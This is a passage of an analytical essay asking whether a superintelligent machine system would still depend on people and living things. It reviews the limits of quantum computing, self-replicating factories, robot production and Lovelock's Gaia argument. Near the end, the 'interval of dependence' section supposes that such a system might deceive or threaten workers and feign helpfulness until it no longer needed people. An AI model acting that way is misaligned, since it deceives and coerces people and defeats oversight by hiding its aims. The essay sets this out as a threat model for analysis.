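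A group of qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s, so 300 qubits have 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes. For this reason, Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) describes 300 qubits as able, in theory, to store more information than there are particles in the known universe. But nobody can read the amplitudes out. *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites Holevo's bound, a theorem which implies that 300 qubits can reliably deliver only about 300 ordinary bits, or fewer than 40 characters of text.

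It's also misleading to say that a quantum computer tries all the answers at once and reads off the best. Suppose a lock has a million possible codes. A quantum computer can hold all million in superposition, meaning that each has some amplitude, and run a single test on all of them together. But measuring at that point gives one code at random, which has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the lock. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) also point out in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that a quantum computer used this way does no better than an ordinary computer making one guess.

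Quantum computers are useful because of interference. Amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same result can cancel, as the peak of one wave cancels the trough of another. A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations that makes the wrong answers mostly cancel and the right ones add up before anyone measures the result.

Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm shows how this works. Suppose one of four boxes contains a prize, and each box starts with an amplitude of ½. A single test flips the sign of the prize box's amplitude, leaving ½, ½, ½ and −½. The machine then reflects each amplitude about the average, ¼, so that an amplitude *a* becomes ½ − *a*. The amplitudes of the three empty boxes go to 0 and that of the prize box goes to 1. The machine therefore finds the prize with certainty after one test, whereas a person opening boxes might need three.

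### Which problems get faster

*On the Theory of Quantum and Towards Practical Computation* (2024) explains that quantum computers can solve only problems that ordinary computers could also solve in principle. Their only advantage is solving some of those problems faster. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a workshop under the US National Quantum Initiative, adds that a quantum computer's elementary operations are unlikely ever to be faster than those of ordinary chips. Any speedup therefore has to come from needing fewer operations, and how many fewer depends on the problem.

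The most famous large gain is in factoring. In 1994 Peter Shor turned the problem of finding a number's factors into one of finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, which repeat every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits the repeat is astronomically long, but a quantum computer can find it by making the amplitudes for wrong repeat lengths cancel. Its running time grows as a modest power of the number of digits, while that of the best known classical methods grows almost exponentially.

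Nobody has proved that classical computers can't factor large numbers quickly. But much of the world's encryption relies on factoring being hard, and Huang and colleagues point out that decades of well-funded effort have not produced a fast classical method.

The other large gain is in simulating quantum matter. Fifty interacting particles that can each be in two states have 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, about a quadrillion, which an exact classical simulation may have to track. Fifty qubits naturally have that many. Huang and colleagues write that finding the lowest-energy state of a quantum system is believed to be hard even for quantum computers, although these computers can efficiently find a state whose energy no small change would lower.

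The gain is much smaller for unstructured search, where the only way to learn anything about a candidate is to test it. With a million candidates, each starts with an amplitude of a thousandth, and each round of Grover's algorithm at first adds about two thousandths to the amplitude of the right one. It takes nearly 800 rounds to bring that amplitude close to 1, while an ordinary computer needs an average of 500,000 tests. In general, the quantum computer needs about √*N* tests for *N* candidates, which is called a quadratic speedup.

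Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better. A test affects the computation only to the extent that the right answer already has amplitude. Nothing distinguishes the right answer at the start, so the machine must spread its amplitude over all *N* candidates, giving each about 1/√*N*. One test can therefore shift the machine's state by only about 2/√*N*, and a measurement can reliably identify the right answer only after on the order of √*N* such shifts.

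The proof covers only blind search, so it leaves open that a quantum computer could solve hard puzzles quickly by using their structure. But without using structure, a quantum computer can't simply pick the right plan, proof or design out of a list of all possible ones. That removes the most tempting reason for thinking that a superintelligence would want quantum hardware. With 2²⁰⁰ candidates, Grover's algorithm would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ tests, or more than 10³⁰.

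### When a quadratic speedup pays

Suppose an ordinary computer checks *f*c candidates a second and a quantum computer checks *f*q. Leaving out small constants, the ordinary computer takes *N*/*f*c seconds to search *N* candidates and the quantum computer takes √*N*/*f*q. The quantum computer is therefore faster only if *N* is greater than (*f*c/*f*q)².

At illustrative rates of 10¹³ checks a second for an ordinary machine and 10³ for a quantum computer, the two break even at 10²⁰ candidates. Each would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The ordinary machine would finish any smaller search first. Splitting the list among a thousand ordinary machines would raise the break-even time to 10¹⁰ seconds, about 317 years. Using a thousand quantum computers would help much less, because splitting a Grover search a thousand ways makes it only about 32 times faster.

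The quantum rate is so low mainly because of error correction. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated that one basic logic step, the Toffoli gate, would take about 170 microseconds on an error-corrected machine made of superconducting circuits. An ordinary 3 GHz processor completes a clock cycle in a third of a nanosecond, about 500,000 times faster. They gave the break-even time as

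*T* = *t*q × (*t*q*S*/*t*c)^(1/(*d*−1))

where *t*q and *t*c are the times that the two machines take for one check, *S* is the gain from running ordinary processors in parallel, and *d* is the power of the speedup (2 for quadratic, 4 for quartic). They applied it to simulated annealing, a standard way of improving a schedule or a route through many small random changes.

| Speedup | One ordinary processor core | Thousandfold parallel gain | Millionfold parallel gain |
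|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a speedup that anyone expects for this problem. The other rows show how much the exponent matters. Babbush and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for problems with larger speedups.

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reached the same conclusion with assumptions even more favourable to quantum computers. They compared a single GPU like NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, with a hypothetical quantum computer that has 10,000 error-corrected qubits. The GPU performs 195 trillion 16-bit multiplications a second and the quantum computer 10,500. For a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup to overtake the GPU within about two weeks, each check could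 use at most 68 simple logic operations, which is too few for any useful check. With a quartic speedup, each check could include 2.8 million multiplications. Today's GPUs are much faster than an A100, which makes the comparison worse for quantum computers.

A superintelligence might build much better quantum computers than Babbush and colleagues assumed. In their model, a thousandfold faster Toffoli gate would cut the 880 years in the table to less than eight hours, because the break-even time for a quadratic speedup falls with the square of the improvement. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody*, a Czech report from October 2026, describes work by Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra in which language models have already redesigned error-corrected quantum circuits for eight tasks. The redesigns cut the combined demand for qubits and running time by factors from about four to more than 9,100.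 These savings don't carry over directly to the table, because they vary between tasks and some are in qubits rather than time, but they are a reason not to treat today's overheads as permanent. Better engineering can't change the square-root limit on blind search, however, because that limit is a theorem.

### Machine learning and the cost of loading data

Machine learning uses a lot of linear algebra. In 2009, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm that solves certain systems of linear equations exponentially faster than known classical methods. Researchers then made hundreds of proposals for quantum machine learning, and in most they assumed that the data was already in the quantum computer, in superposition.

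Loading data into a quantum computer is slow. Hoefler and colleagues estimated that their imagined machine could take in one gigabit a second, 10,000 times less than the GPU. At that rate, loading a language model with a trillion one-byte weights, or eight trillion bits, would take more than two hours. If the machine had to reload the weights for every token, it would produce about eleven tokens a day. They concluded that quantum computers suit problems that need a lot of computing on little data, but language models use a lot of data relative to the computing they do.

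Some of the claimed speedups have also disappeared. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any known classical one. Ewin Tang's *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018) then presented an ordinary algorithm that was only polynomially slower than the quantum one. The quantum algorithm needed the data in a special structure that let it quickly prepare a superposition. Tang saw that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with large entries more likely to come up, and that a modest sample is enough to make good recommendations. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), the exponential advantage came only from assumptions about the input, though the quantum version might still be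 faster in practice. Researchers then removed several other claimed speedups in a similar way. The 2009 algorithm still has its speedup, but many of its proposed uses now offer only modest gains.

The best recent evidence for quantum machine learning comes from *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026). The quantum computer rotates its qubits slightly for each piece of data and then discards that piece, so it never stores the dataset. After enough pieces, the combined rotations closely approximate looking up the whole dataset in superposition. This takes a large amount of data, because the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of lookups.

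Zhao and colleagues proved that a very small quantum computer can use this method to classify items, compress data and solve linear systems, and that a classical machine needs exponentially more memory to do the same with the same stream of data. The proof doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. They also simulated the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The simulated quantum computer used fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits, while the classical methods they tested needed ten thousand to a million times as many units of memory for the same work.

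This is a real advantage in memory, but memory is cheap. A million times 60 is 60 million stored numbers, which at four bytes each would take up 240 megabytes, and an ordinary phone can hold that. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory may be faster in practice. The saving grows with the size of the problem, so it could matter for streams of data too large to store, such as those from telescopes and particle colliders. But the tasks for which the advantage has been proven are simple by the standards of modern AI, and nobody has shown a comparable gain for training or running a large language model.

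IBM (2026) reported in November that the energy company E.ON had achieved a 15-fold speedup in quantum machine learning on IBM's Nighthawk chip, but the speedup was relative to an earlier IBM quantum chip, not an ordinary computer.

### Quantum hardware in late 2026

About one qubit in 1,000 fails, compared with one bit in a billion billion in ordinary computers, according to Live Science's *World's 1st fault-tolerant quantum computer launching this year* (2024). Engineers reduce these errors by spreading the information in one *logical* qubit over several physical ones. Repeated checks reveal where an error has occurred without revealing the information itself, and an ordinary computer works out how to correct the error. This helps only if the physical qubits are reliable enough, because otherwise adding more of them adds more errors than the checks can remove.

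Several machines have now passed that threshold. In October 2026 the company Quantinuum reported that logical qubits on Helios, its 98-qubit machine, had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking. The comparable figure for Google's Willow chip was 772, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. Errors fell about twelvefold when the group of physical qubits grew from 7 to 19, and about twelvefold again when it grew to 37.

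These figures are for storing information, and computing with it is harder. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) gives about seven errors per 100,000 simple operations between two logical qubits. At 37 physical qubits each, Helios has room for only two logical qubits, while known useful applications need around 100. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would provide 100 logical ones with error rates of one in a trillion. Reaching that rate from the current memory error rate of five in a million would take six or seven more twelvefold reductions, and nobody yet knows whether errors will keep falling by that factor.

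IBM and the University of Chicago used more logical qubits with weaker protection. IBM (2026) announced in July that they had run 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits and finished a task in 15 minutes that leading classical methods could not complete in a feasible time. The task, producing random-looking patterns that are hard to imitate, has no practical use in itself.

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that a few useful simulations might become possible with a million to a billion operations, and that broad use in chemistry, materials and codebreaking would take a billion to a trillion. The figures below for IBM's planned machines come from Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra* and from IBM's June announcement that it would invest more than $10 billion over five years (IBM, 2026).

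| Machine or experiment | Date | Qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Chicago experiment | July 2026 | 70 logical | 2,415 between pairs of qubits |
| IBM Nighthawk r2 | September 2026 | 120 physical | more than 7,500 |
| IBM Starling | planned for 2029 | 200 logical | 100 million |
| IBM Blue Jay | planned for after Starling | 2,000 | 1 billion |

Even if IBM builds everything on this list, Blue Jay will only just reach the range for broad use. Progress could be faster, since Quantinuum also plans a fully error-corrected machine, Apollo, for 2029.

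None of these machines replaces ordinary chips. Quantinuum (2026) described a computation on its Helios quantum computer in which NVIDIA processors worked out the error corrections while it was still running. This work increases with the size of the quantum computer, so a large one will need a good deal of conventional computing just to keep working.

### Why entanglement does not remove delay

Two particles are entangled when their measurement results are linked in a way that neither particle's state explains by itself. Physicists can prepare a pair of qubits that always give the same result, 0 half the time and 1 the other half. If one is measured and gives 0, the other will give 0 as well, even at the other end of the galaxy. People sometimes infer from this that an entangled network could think as one mind with no delay between its parts.

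Alice can't use entanglement to send Bob even a single bit, because she can't choose her measurement result. Half the time both get 0 and half the time both get 1, so Bob sees an even mixture of 0s and 1s. He sees the same mixture if she doesn't measure at all. She can also make a different measurement that leaves Bob's qubit in one of two superpositions, but each still gives him 0 half the time. Nothing she does changes Bob's odds, a result known as the no-communication theorem. The correlation appears only when they compare results, which requires an ordinary message that travels no faster than light.

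Quantum teleportation has the same limit. It transfers one qubit's state to another qubit elsewhere, but the receiver can't use the state until two ordinary bits arrive from the sender.

Entanglement does things that no classical system can. Huang and colleagues compare the simplest case to a pair of socks, where someone who finds a left sock knows that the other is a right one. But when two people each choose at random between different measurements of an entangled pair, their results can match more closely than any pre-arranged socks would allow. This helps with secure communication and some coordination problems, but not with speed.

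Quantum hardware could even make it harder for machines to share knowledge. No device can copy an unknown quantum state, so knowledge stored only in a quantum state could not be copied between machines the way a file of weights can. Zhao and colleagues' method avoids this problem because its final output is an ordinary classical model, which can be copied.

### What a machine civilisation would use them for

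Chemistry and materials are the most promising uses. A molecule takes little data to describe but an enormous calculation to analyse, and the answer may be a single number, such as the energy of a reaction. This fits Hoefler and colleagues' rule that quantum computers suit problems with much computing and little data. Better catalysts, batteries and superconductors would help a civilisation of machines maintain itself. Still, classical methods can be hard to beat. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes a quantum calculation of a two-dimensional magnet that outperformed brute-force simulation, but researchers later reproduced it on ordinary computers by making better use of the problem's structure.

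Quantum sensors could measure time, gravity and magnetic fields more precisely than classical ones, and they don't need a large quantum computer. Codebreaking might matter more in a contest between rival systems, because the first to own a big enough quantum computer could read the others' messages if they were protected by factoring-based encryption. That advantage would shrink as rivals moved to newer encryption based on problems believed to be hard for quantum computers too.

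Hoefler and colleagues expect current quantum algorithms to bring no practical gain in weather forecasting, database search or many approaches to training AI. The same applies to running a language model, controlling a robot and most everyday planning, because these need large amounts of data or quick answers. A superintelligence would therefore probably do most of its thinking on ordinary chips and use a quantum computer for occasional problems in physics or chemistry.

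Quantum computers may yet prove useful for tasks closer to thinking. Huang and colleagues prove that some quantum advantages are impossible to predict with classical resources alone, so the list of known advantages is surely incomplete. But after three decades of research, the well-established large gains are still mostly in codebreaking and quantum simulation. Even a more general advantage would not make living matter necessary, since the leading designs use superconducting circuits, trapped ions or single atoms held by lasers.

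## Sensors, robots and factories without human labour

A computer made of superconducting circuits or ordinary chips has no living parts, but people still have to build it, cool it and replace what breaks. To need no biology for their upkeep, machines would have to do all of this work themselves, from mining ore to replacing failed cables, through every later generation of hardware.

### The human work behind AI

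Machines already do most of the heavy work in the industries that AI depends on, while people mostly do the jobs that vary from day to day.

| Stage | What machines mostly do | What people mostly do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | dig, crush, haul, smelt | prospect, plan, maintain the equipment |
| Chipmaking | carry wafers, print and etch patterns | install and tune the tools, trace defects |
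| Power supply | generate, balance supply and demand | build plants and lines, inspect, repair storm damage |
| Transport | carry the load | drive lorries, load and unload, mend vehicles |
| Data centres | restart failed jobs on spare machines | build, wire, swap broken parts |

Data centres need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Most were hardware faults. Meta reported that software handled nearly all of them and that staff had to intervene significantly only three times, but restarting a job on other machines doesn't repair the broken one. At the same rate per GPU, the 40,000-GPU site that NVIDIA describes would have about 19 interruptions a day.

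*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) compares an industrial nation to a growing organism made of people and machines that together reproduce themselves. On this view, self-replicating industry is at least two centuries old, and the open question is whether it could continue without people.

### How a machine can copy itself

Some people have argued that no machine could build a copy of itself, even in principle. Their example is that a car plant makes cars, but no number of cars could make a car plant. A subtler objection is that a machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

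The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in the mid-twentieth century. He imagined a machine with an arm and a memory tape, moving about among spare parts. It picks up parts, checks each against the tape, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones together. Once it has built a second body, it copies its tape onto a blank one in the new machine and switches that machine on. The tape has to describe only the body, not itself, because the first machine follows it as instructions and then copies it mark by mark.

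Von Neumann later proved that a version of this works on a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. So self-replication is logically possible. But the proof doesn't establish how much a real machine could do without help, because the imaginary one doesn't have to make or find its parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

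### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory meant to work without a supply of ready-made parts. It would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed" and then use lunar soil and sunlight to produce its own mass in new machinery every year. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives its initial width as 120 metres and its power demand as 1.7 megawatts. Robots would strip-mine the soil, a chemical plant would separate the elements, other machines would make and assemble the parts, and a roof of solar cells would supply the electricity.

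The main difficulty was closure, meaning that the factory had to make every kind of part that its own machinery contained, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that it also had to make the tools that make the parts. Adding a machine to make a missing part can leave more parts missing, because the new machine has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary (1981) observe that this process ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one further part. With an average of 0.9, the final parts list is ten times as long as the original, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10.

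Full closure also requires a lot of digging, because some elements are rare in lunar soil. The NASA team calculated how much soil a factory would have to process for three mixes of materials.

| Mix of materials | Elements needed | Kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's simplified lunar factory | 18 | 45 |
| Average non-fuel materials that people use | 28 | 1,631 |
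| US industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 |

For all three mixes, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for 90 per cent closure. Closing the last 10 per cent would take ten to a thousand times as much. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest that it may be cheaper to make 90 to 95 per cent of the factory's mass on the Moon and import the rest as "vitamins". Freitas and Zachary's examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

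The design still aimed for full closure of materials, parts and energy, and included a 7-tonne chip plant. That estimate now looks very low. One of the machines that the Dutch company ASML builds to print the finest patterns on chips weighs around 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed. A lunar factory could control its robots with much cruder chips, but a superintelligence probably couldn't run on them.

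The study's growth figures also depend on the generous assumption that all existing units work together on each new one. One unit takes a year to build the second, two take half a year to build the third, and so on. Freitas and Zachary calculate that output could reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years and more than 4 billion after 18, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time. If each unit built only its own copy, the number of units would double every year, and output after 18 years would be about 13 million tonnes a year, some 300 times less.

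*Bootstrapping Space Industry* proposes a more gradual route, landing 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate the machines remotely at first, and each generation of machines would make more of its own parts. The industry would eventually have at least 156 tonnes of equipment, including 60 humanoid robots. Industry on Earth would probably approach closure in the same piecemeal way.

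Freitas and Zachary distinguish matter, energy and information closure. A factory has information closure when it can direct all of its own work. That was a distant hope in 1980. A superintelligence would, by definition, come close to providing it immediately, but would still lack the machines to do the physical work.

### One per cent of a billion tonnes

Suppose machines on Earth reached 99 per cent closure by mass. A stock of a billion tonnes of machines would still include ten million tonnes of parts from outside. If the stock doubled every year, demand for those parts would double every year too. Even without growth, machines that lasted ten years would need a million tonnes of replacement parts from outside each year.

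Mass is also a poor guide to how hard something is to make. Chipmakers bought about 12 billion square inches of silicon wafers in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. At the usual thickness, those wafers weighed about 14,000 tonnes, or little more than a thousandth of one per cent of a billion tonnes. So a system could make 99.99 per cent of its own parts by mass and still rely on outside suppliers for every chip.

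The supply of an essential outside input limits the growth of everything else. Suppose robot factories double every year, but the outside supply of chips doubles only every three years. Once the spare chips run out, robot output can double only every three years too. Using fewer chips per robot would help only until no further savings were possible. If the system made its own chips, it could move steel, power and robots into chipmaking until supply caught up.

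Robot makers already face a similar limit. Each major joint of a humanoid robot needs a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, one of the main precision types, a year. At six per humanoid, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else buys any. The world also makes 7 billion cameras a year, but making more of them wouldn't increase humanoid production without more reducers. Denain and Rivière think that reducer output could rise 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged, because making reducers, unlike making chips, doesn't require clean rooms or nanometre precision.

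Human labour is the most important outside input on Earth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a few jobs that only people can do would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on people being able to switch jobs easily, and a former cashier would need years of training to service a lithography machine.

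### The case for an industrial explosion

When a country's population doubles, its output tends to double too, once it has built enough homes, tools and factories for the extra people. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that if factories could also make machine workers to replace human ones, growth would be limited by how quickly the machine economy could copy itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes this happening in stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots build robots, and eventually much smaller machines copy themselves far faster.

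Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has worked out how fast the second stage could go. His method is easiest to follow in an economy with only one good. Suppose that each unit of yearly output uses up *a* units of goods along the way, wears out *d* units of equipment and requires *b* units of equipment to be in place. If the owners reinvest everything that is left, the economy grows at a rate of

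*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*b*

With *a* = 0.4, *d* = 0.1 and *b* = 1, growth is 0.5 a year and output doubles in about 1.4 years. Binder does the same calculation for about 400 industries, using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. The result is the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together.

His longer account, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the complications one at a time. The figures below are for plants that run around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance.

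| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice the equipment for mining, and costlier energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

The economy grows much more slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without workers to staff them. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise only to 18 months.

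These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Construction and machinery make up about 6 per cent of US output and would have to grow to more than a third. Binder estimates that total output would take several years to double for the first time, and that electricity generation would take about four. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

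A reader who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), objects that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The objection seems right, because the calculation assumes full automation, and Binder accepts that people who predict slow growth may be right to doubt that assumption. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that machines able to replicate themselves would greatly speed up growth, whereas automating research alone might not. A superintelligence without robots might therefore transform science much sooner than it transformed industry.

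### What robots can do

There are many robots in the world, but very few do varied manual work. Denain and Rivière give these estimates for 2025.

| Type | Production in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

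The steep growth in humanoid robots started from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière add that most current humanoids can't do much useful work, so people buy them mainly for research and marketing. Prices are falling quickly. Binder puts Unitree's child-sized G1 at about $13,500 and Tesla's reported target for its full-sized Optimus at $20,000. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But the robot would have to match the worker for a thousand hours, and no current humanoid is known to do so across a normal range of jobs.

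In one of the better-documented trials, robots made by the company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, and that the forearm was the hardware that failed most often. The company's target was to place over 99 per cent of parts correctly. In the same month another company, Physical Intelligence, reported that a robot running its software had made espresso for 13 hours, and that another had folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. Makers of conventional industrial arms, which repeat a fixed movement, commonly quote tens of thousands of hours between failures.

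A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step job only 37 per cent of the time if a single mistake ends the job. At 99.99 per cent per step, it will finish 99 per cent of the time. Robots that notice their mistakes and try again can do much better than this, but some mistakes, such as cracking a wafer, are permanent.

Binder argues that the obstacle to skilled robots has been control rather than machinery. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots, so a mechanical body can do skilled work when a competent mind controls it. This is a strong argument that a superintelligence could get a lot out of even mediocre robots. It is weaker evidence about cost, because people have mostly used remote control where nobody could safely or practically be present.

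Robots that build robots are not new either. Freitas and Zachary describe the Japanese company FANUC's plans for a factory near Lake Yamanaka where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention", with only 100 supervisory staff and about $70 million worth of goods produced in the first year. Explosive growth did not follow, presumably because people still supplied the materials, the components and the demand for what the robots made. Automating one step of production makes that step cheaper but does not change the other steps.

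### Machine senses

Machines can already sense far more than people can, including radio waves, X-rays, infrared light, ultrasound and magnetic fields. The LIGO observatories can measure a change in distance much smaller than the width of a proton. Basic sensors are cheap and plentiful. Denain and Rivière count 31 billion tiny mechanical sensors a year, the kind a phone uses to detect which way up it is.

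Touch is the main weakness. The palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, in skin that stretches, survives knocks and heals. Robot fingertips can be very sensitive, and some use a small camera to track how a soft pad deforms. But covering a whole hand in durable artificial skin is still difficult. People depend on touch more than they realise, and struggle even to strike a match when their fingertips are numb.

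Touch may be less essential for machines, however. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A factory designed for robots could also avoid tasks that need delicate fingers, for example by fixing the tool directly to the arm. Repairing equipment designed for human hands would be harder, and at first almost all equipment would be of this kind.

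### Why the build-up could take longer

Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. In their main scenario, demand for capable robots surges at the end of 2027. They think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 seems clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that ordinary people manage the expansion and they leave out robots building robots, so a superintelligence might expand production faster. They estimate that making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

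Chipmaking is probably the hardest industry for machines to take over, because much of what its skilled workers know has never been written down. Intel built new chip plants under a policy called "Copy Exactly!" because its engineers could not be sure which small differences would ruin the chips. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had plenty of money and was copying its own process when it built its first Arizona plant, but in 2023 it delayed the plant, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help.

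A superintelligence could probably work out much of what those technicians know, but it would still have to test its ideas on real wafers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that progress will speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. An advanced chip spends about three months in the plant. If a new process needed ten rounds of trials, each depending on the results of the last, developing it would take two and a half years, however fast the designer thought. Running many variants at once or testing partly finished wafers would shorten this.

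Governments could also refuse permits. Binder replies that the profits would be enormous and that some country would grant permits. This is plausible for robot factories, which many countries could build. It's less convincing for the most advanced chips, because only a few companies can make them and their suppliers are in several countries, so a handful of governments could delay production. Money is less likely to be the obstacle. If robots paid for themselves in weeks, investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction crews, which Binder expects would raise the prices of physical goods at first.

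A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests a faster route that would undermine the no-biology claim: growing robots out of living tissue. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days and don't need a worldwide supply chain. Nobody knows how to grow such robots, and a fly is far from being able to do a miner's work. But a superintelligence that needed to act quickly might choose biology for its upkeep even if it could eventually manage without it.

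### The interval of dependence

There seems to be no physical reason why machines couldn't eventually do all their own maintenance and manufacturing, but they may not be able to when one of them first becomes superintelligent. If that happened at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière's trend implies that the world would be making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year. Several hundred million people work in manufacturing alone. Even if the world made 10 million robots a year and each worked the hours of four people, it would take about ten years to match that workforce.

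A machine system would not have to replace all those people, because it would not need consumer goods such as shoes or breakfast cereal. It would need the parts of industry that supply chips, power, robots and repairs. It could also make its existing hardware last longer by stockpiling spares and moving work off broken machines. With good preparation, the interval might therefore be a few years. It could be decades if chipmaking proved very hard to learn, or quite short if companies had already automated most of industry before superintelligence arrived.

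During the interval, the system would need some people's cooperation, but not everyone's. It could pay workers, who might not know or care who employed them, and it could also deceive or threaten them. AI-directed human labour, the first of Forethought's stages, would look like ordinary employment. A system with hostile aims would have good reason to be helpful until it no longer needed people, so good behaviour in this period would be weak evidence of how it would act later.

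People would also find it hard to use their leverage. Power-station crews could shut down a data centre by walking out, but in most places they would cut power to the local hospital too. And companies would have strong commercial reasons to automate those crews' jobs, regardless of any AI's goals.

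## Whether machines would need the living world

A system that had automated the last of those jobs would need no biology for its upkeep, but it might still need a living world around it. Today's chipmakers use materials that come from living things. They get their silicon by heating quartz with carbon, usually from coal, charcoal and wood chips. Carbon taken from carbon dioxide would also work, though it would take more energy, and NASA's lunar factory was meant to run on rock and sunlight alone. Machines could probably replace most materials that industry takes from living things, but a stable climate might be harder to replace.

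### Lovelock's argument

The British scientist James Lovelock developed the Gaia hypothesis in the 1970s with the microbiologist Lynn Margulis. It holds that living things and their planet form one self-regulating system that keeps the Earth fit for life. His book *Novacene* (2019) predicts that electronic beings will soon design themselves and think thousands of times faster than people. He did not expect them to fight us. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, he wrote that these beings would need people and "the whole organic world" to keep the Earth cool.

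Lovelock credited life with keeping the oceans from boiling away as the Sun grew much brighter. Plankton, for example, build shells out of dissolved carbon, and the shells sink and turn into chalk, which keeps that carbon out of the air. In another extract, *Gaia's Fever*, he put the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average temperature of 47°C. Beyond that, warmth would evaporate more water, the vapour would trap more warmth, and the Earth would end up like Venus, where electronics would fail too. So machines would have a selfish reason to protect whatever keeps the planet cool.

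Lovelock and Andrew Watson used a computer model called Daisyworld, described in Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, to show how such regulation could work without planning. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their planet, while white ones reflect it and cool the planet. White daisies spread when it gets too hot and black ones when it gets too cold, so the temperature stays fairly steady. The cooling doesn't require the daisies to be alive, since white tiles would also reflect sunlight if somebody laid them.

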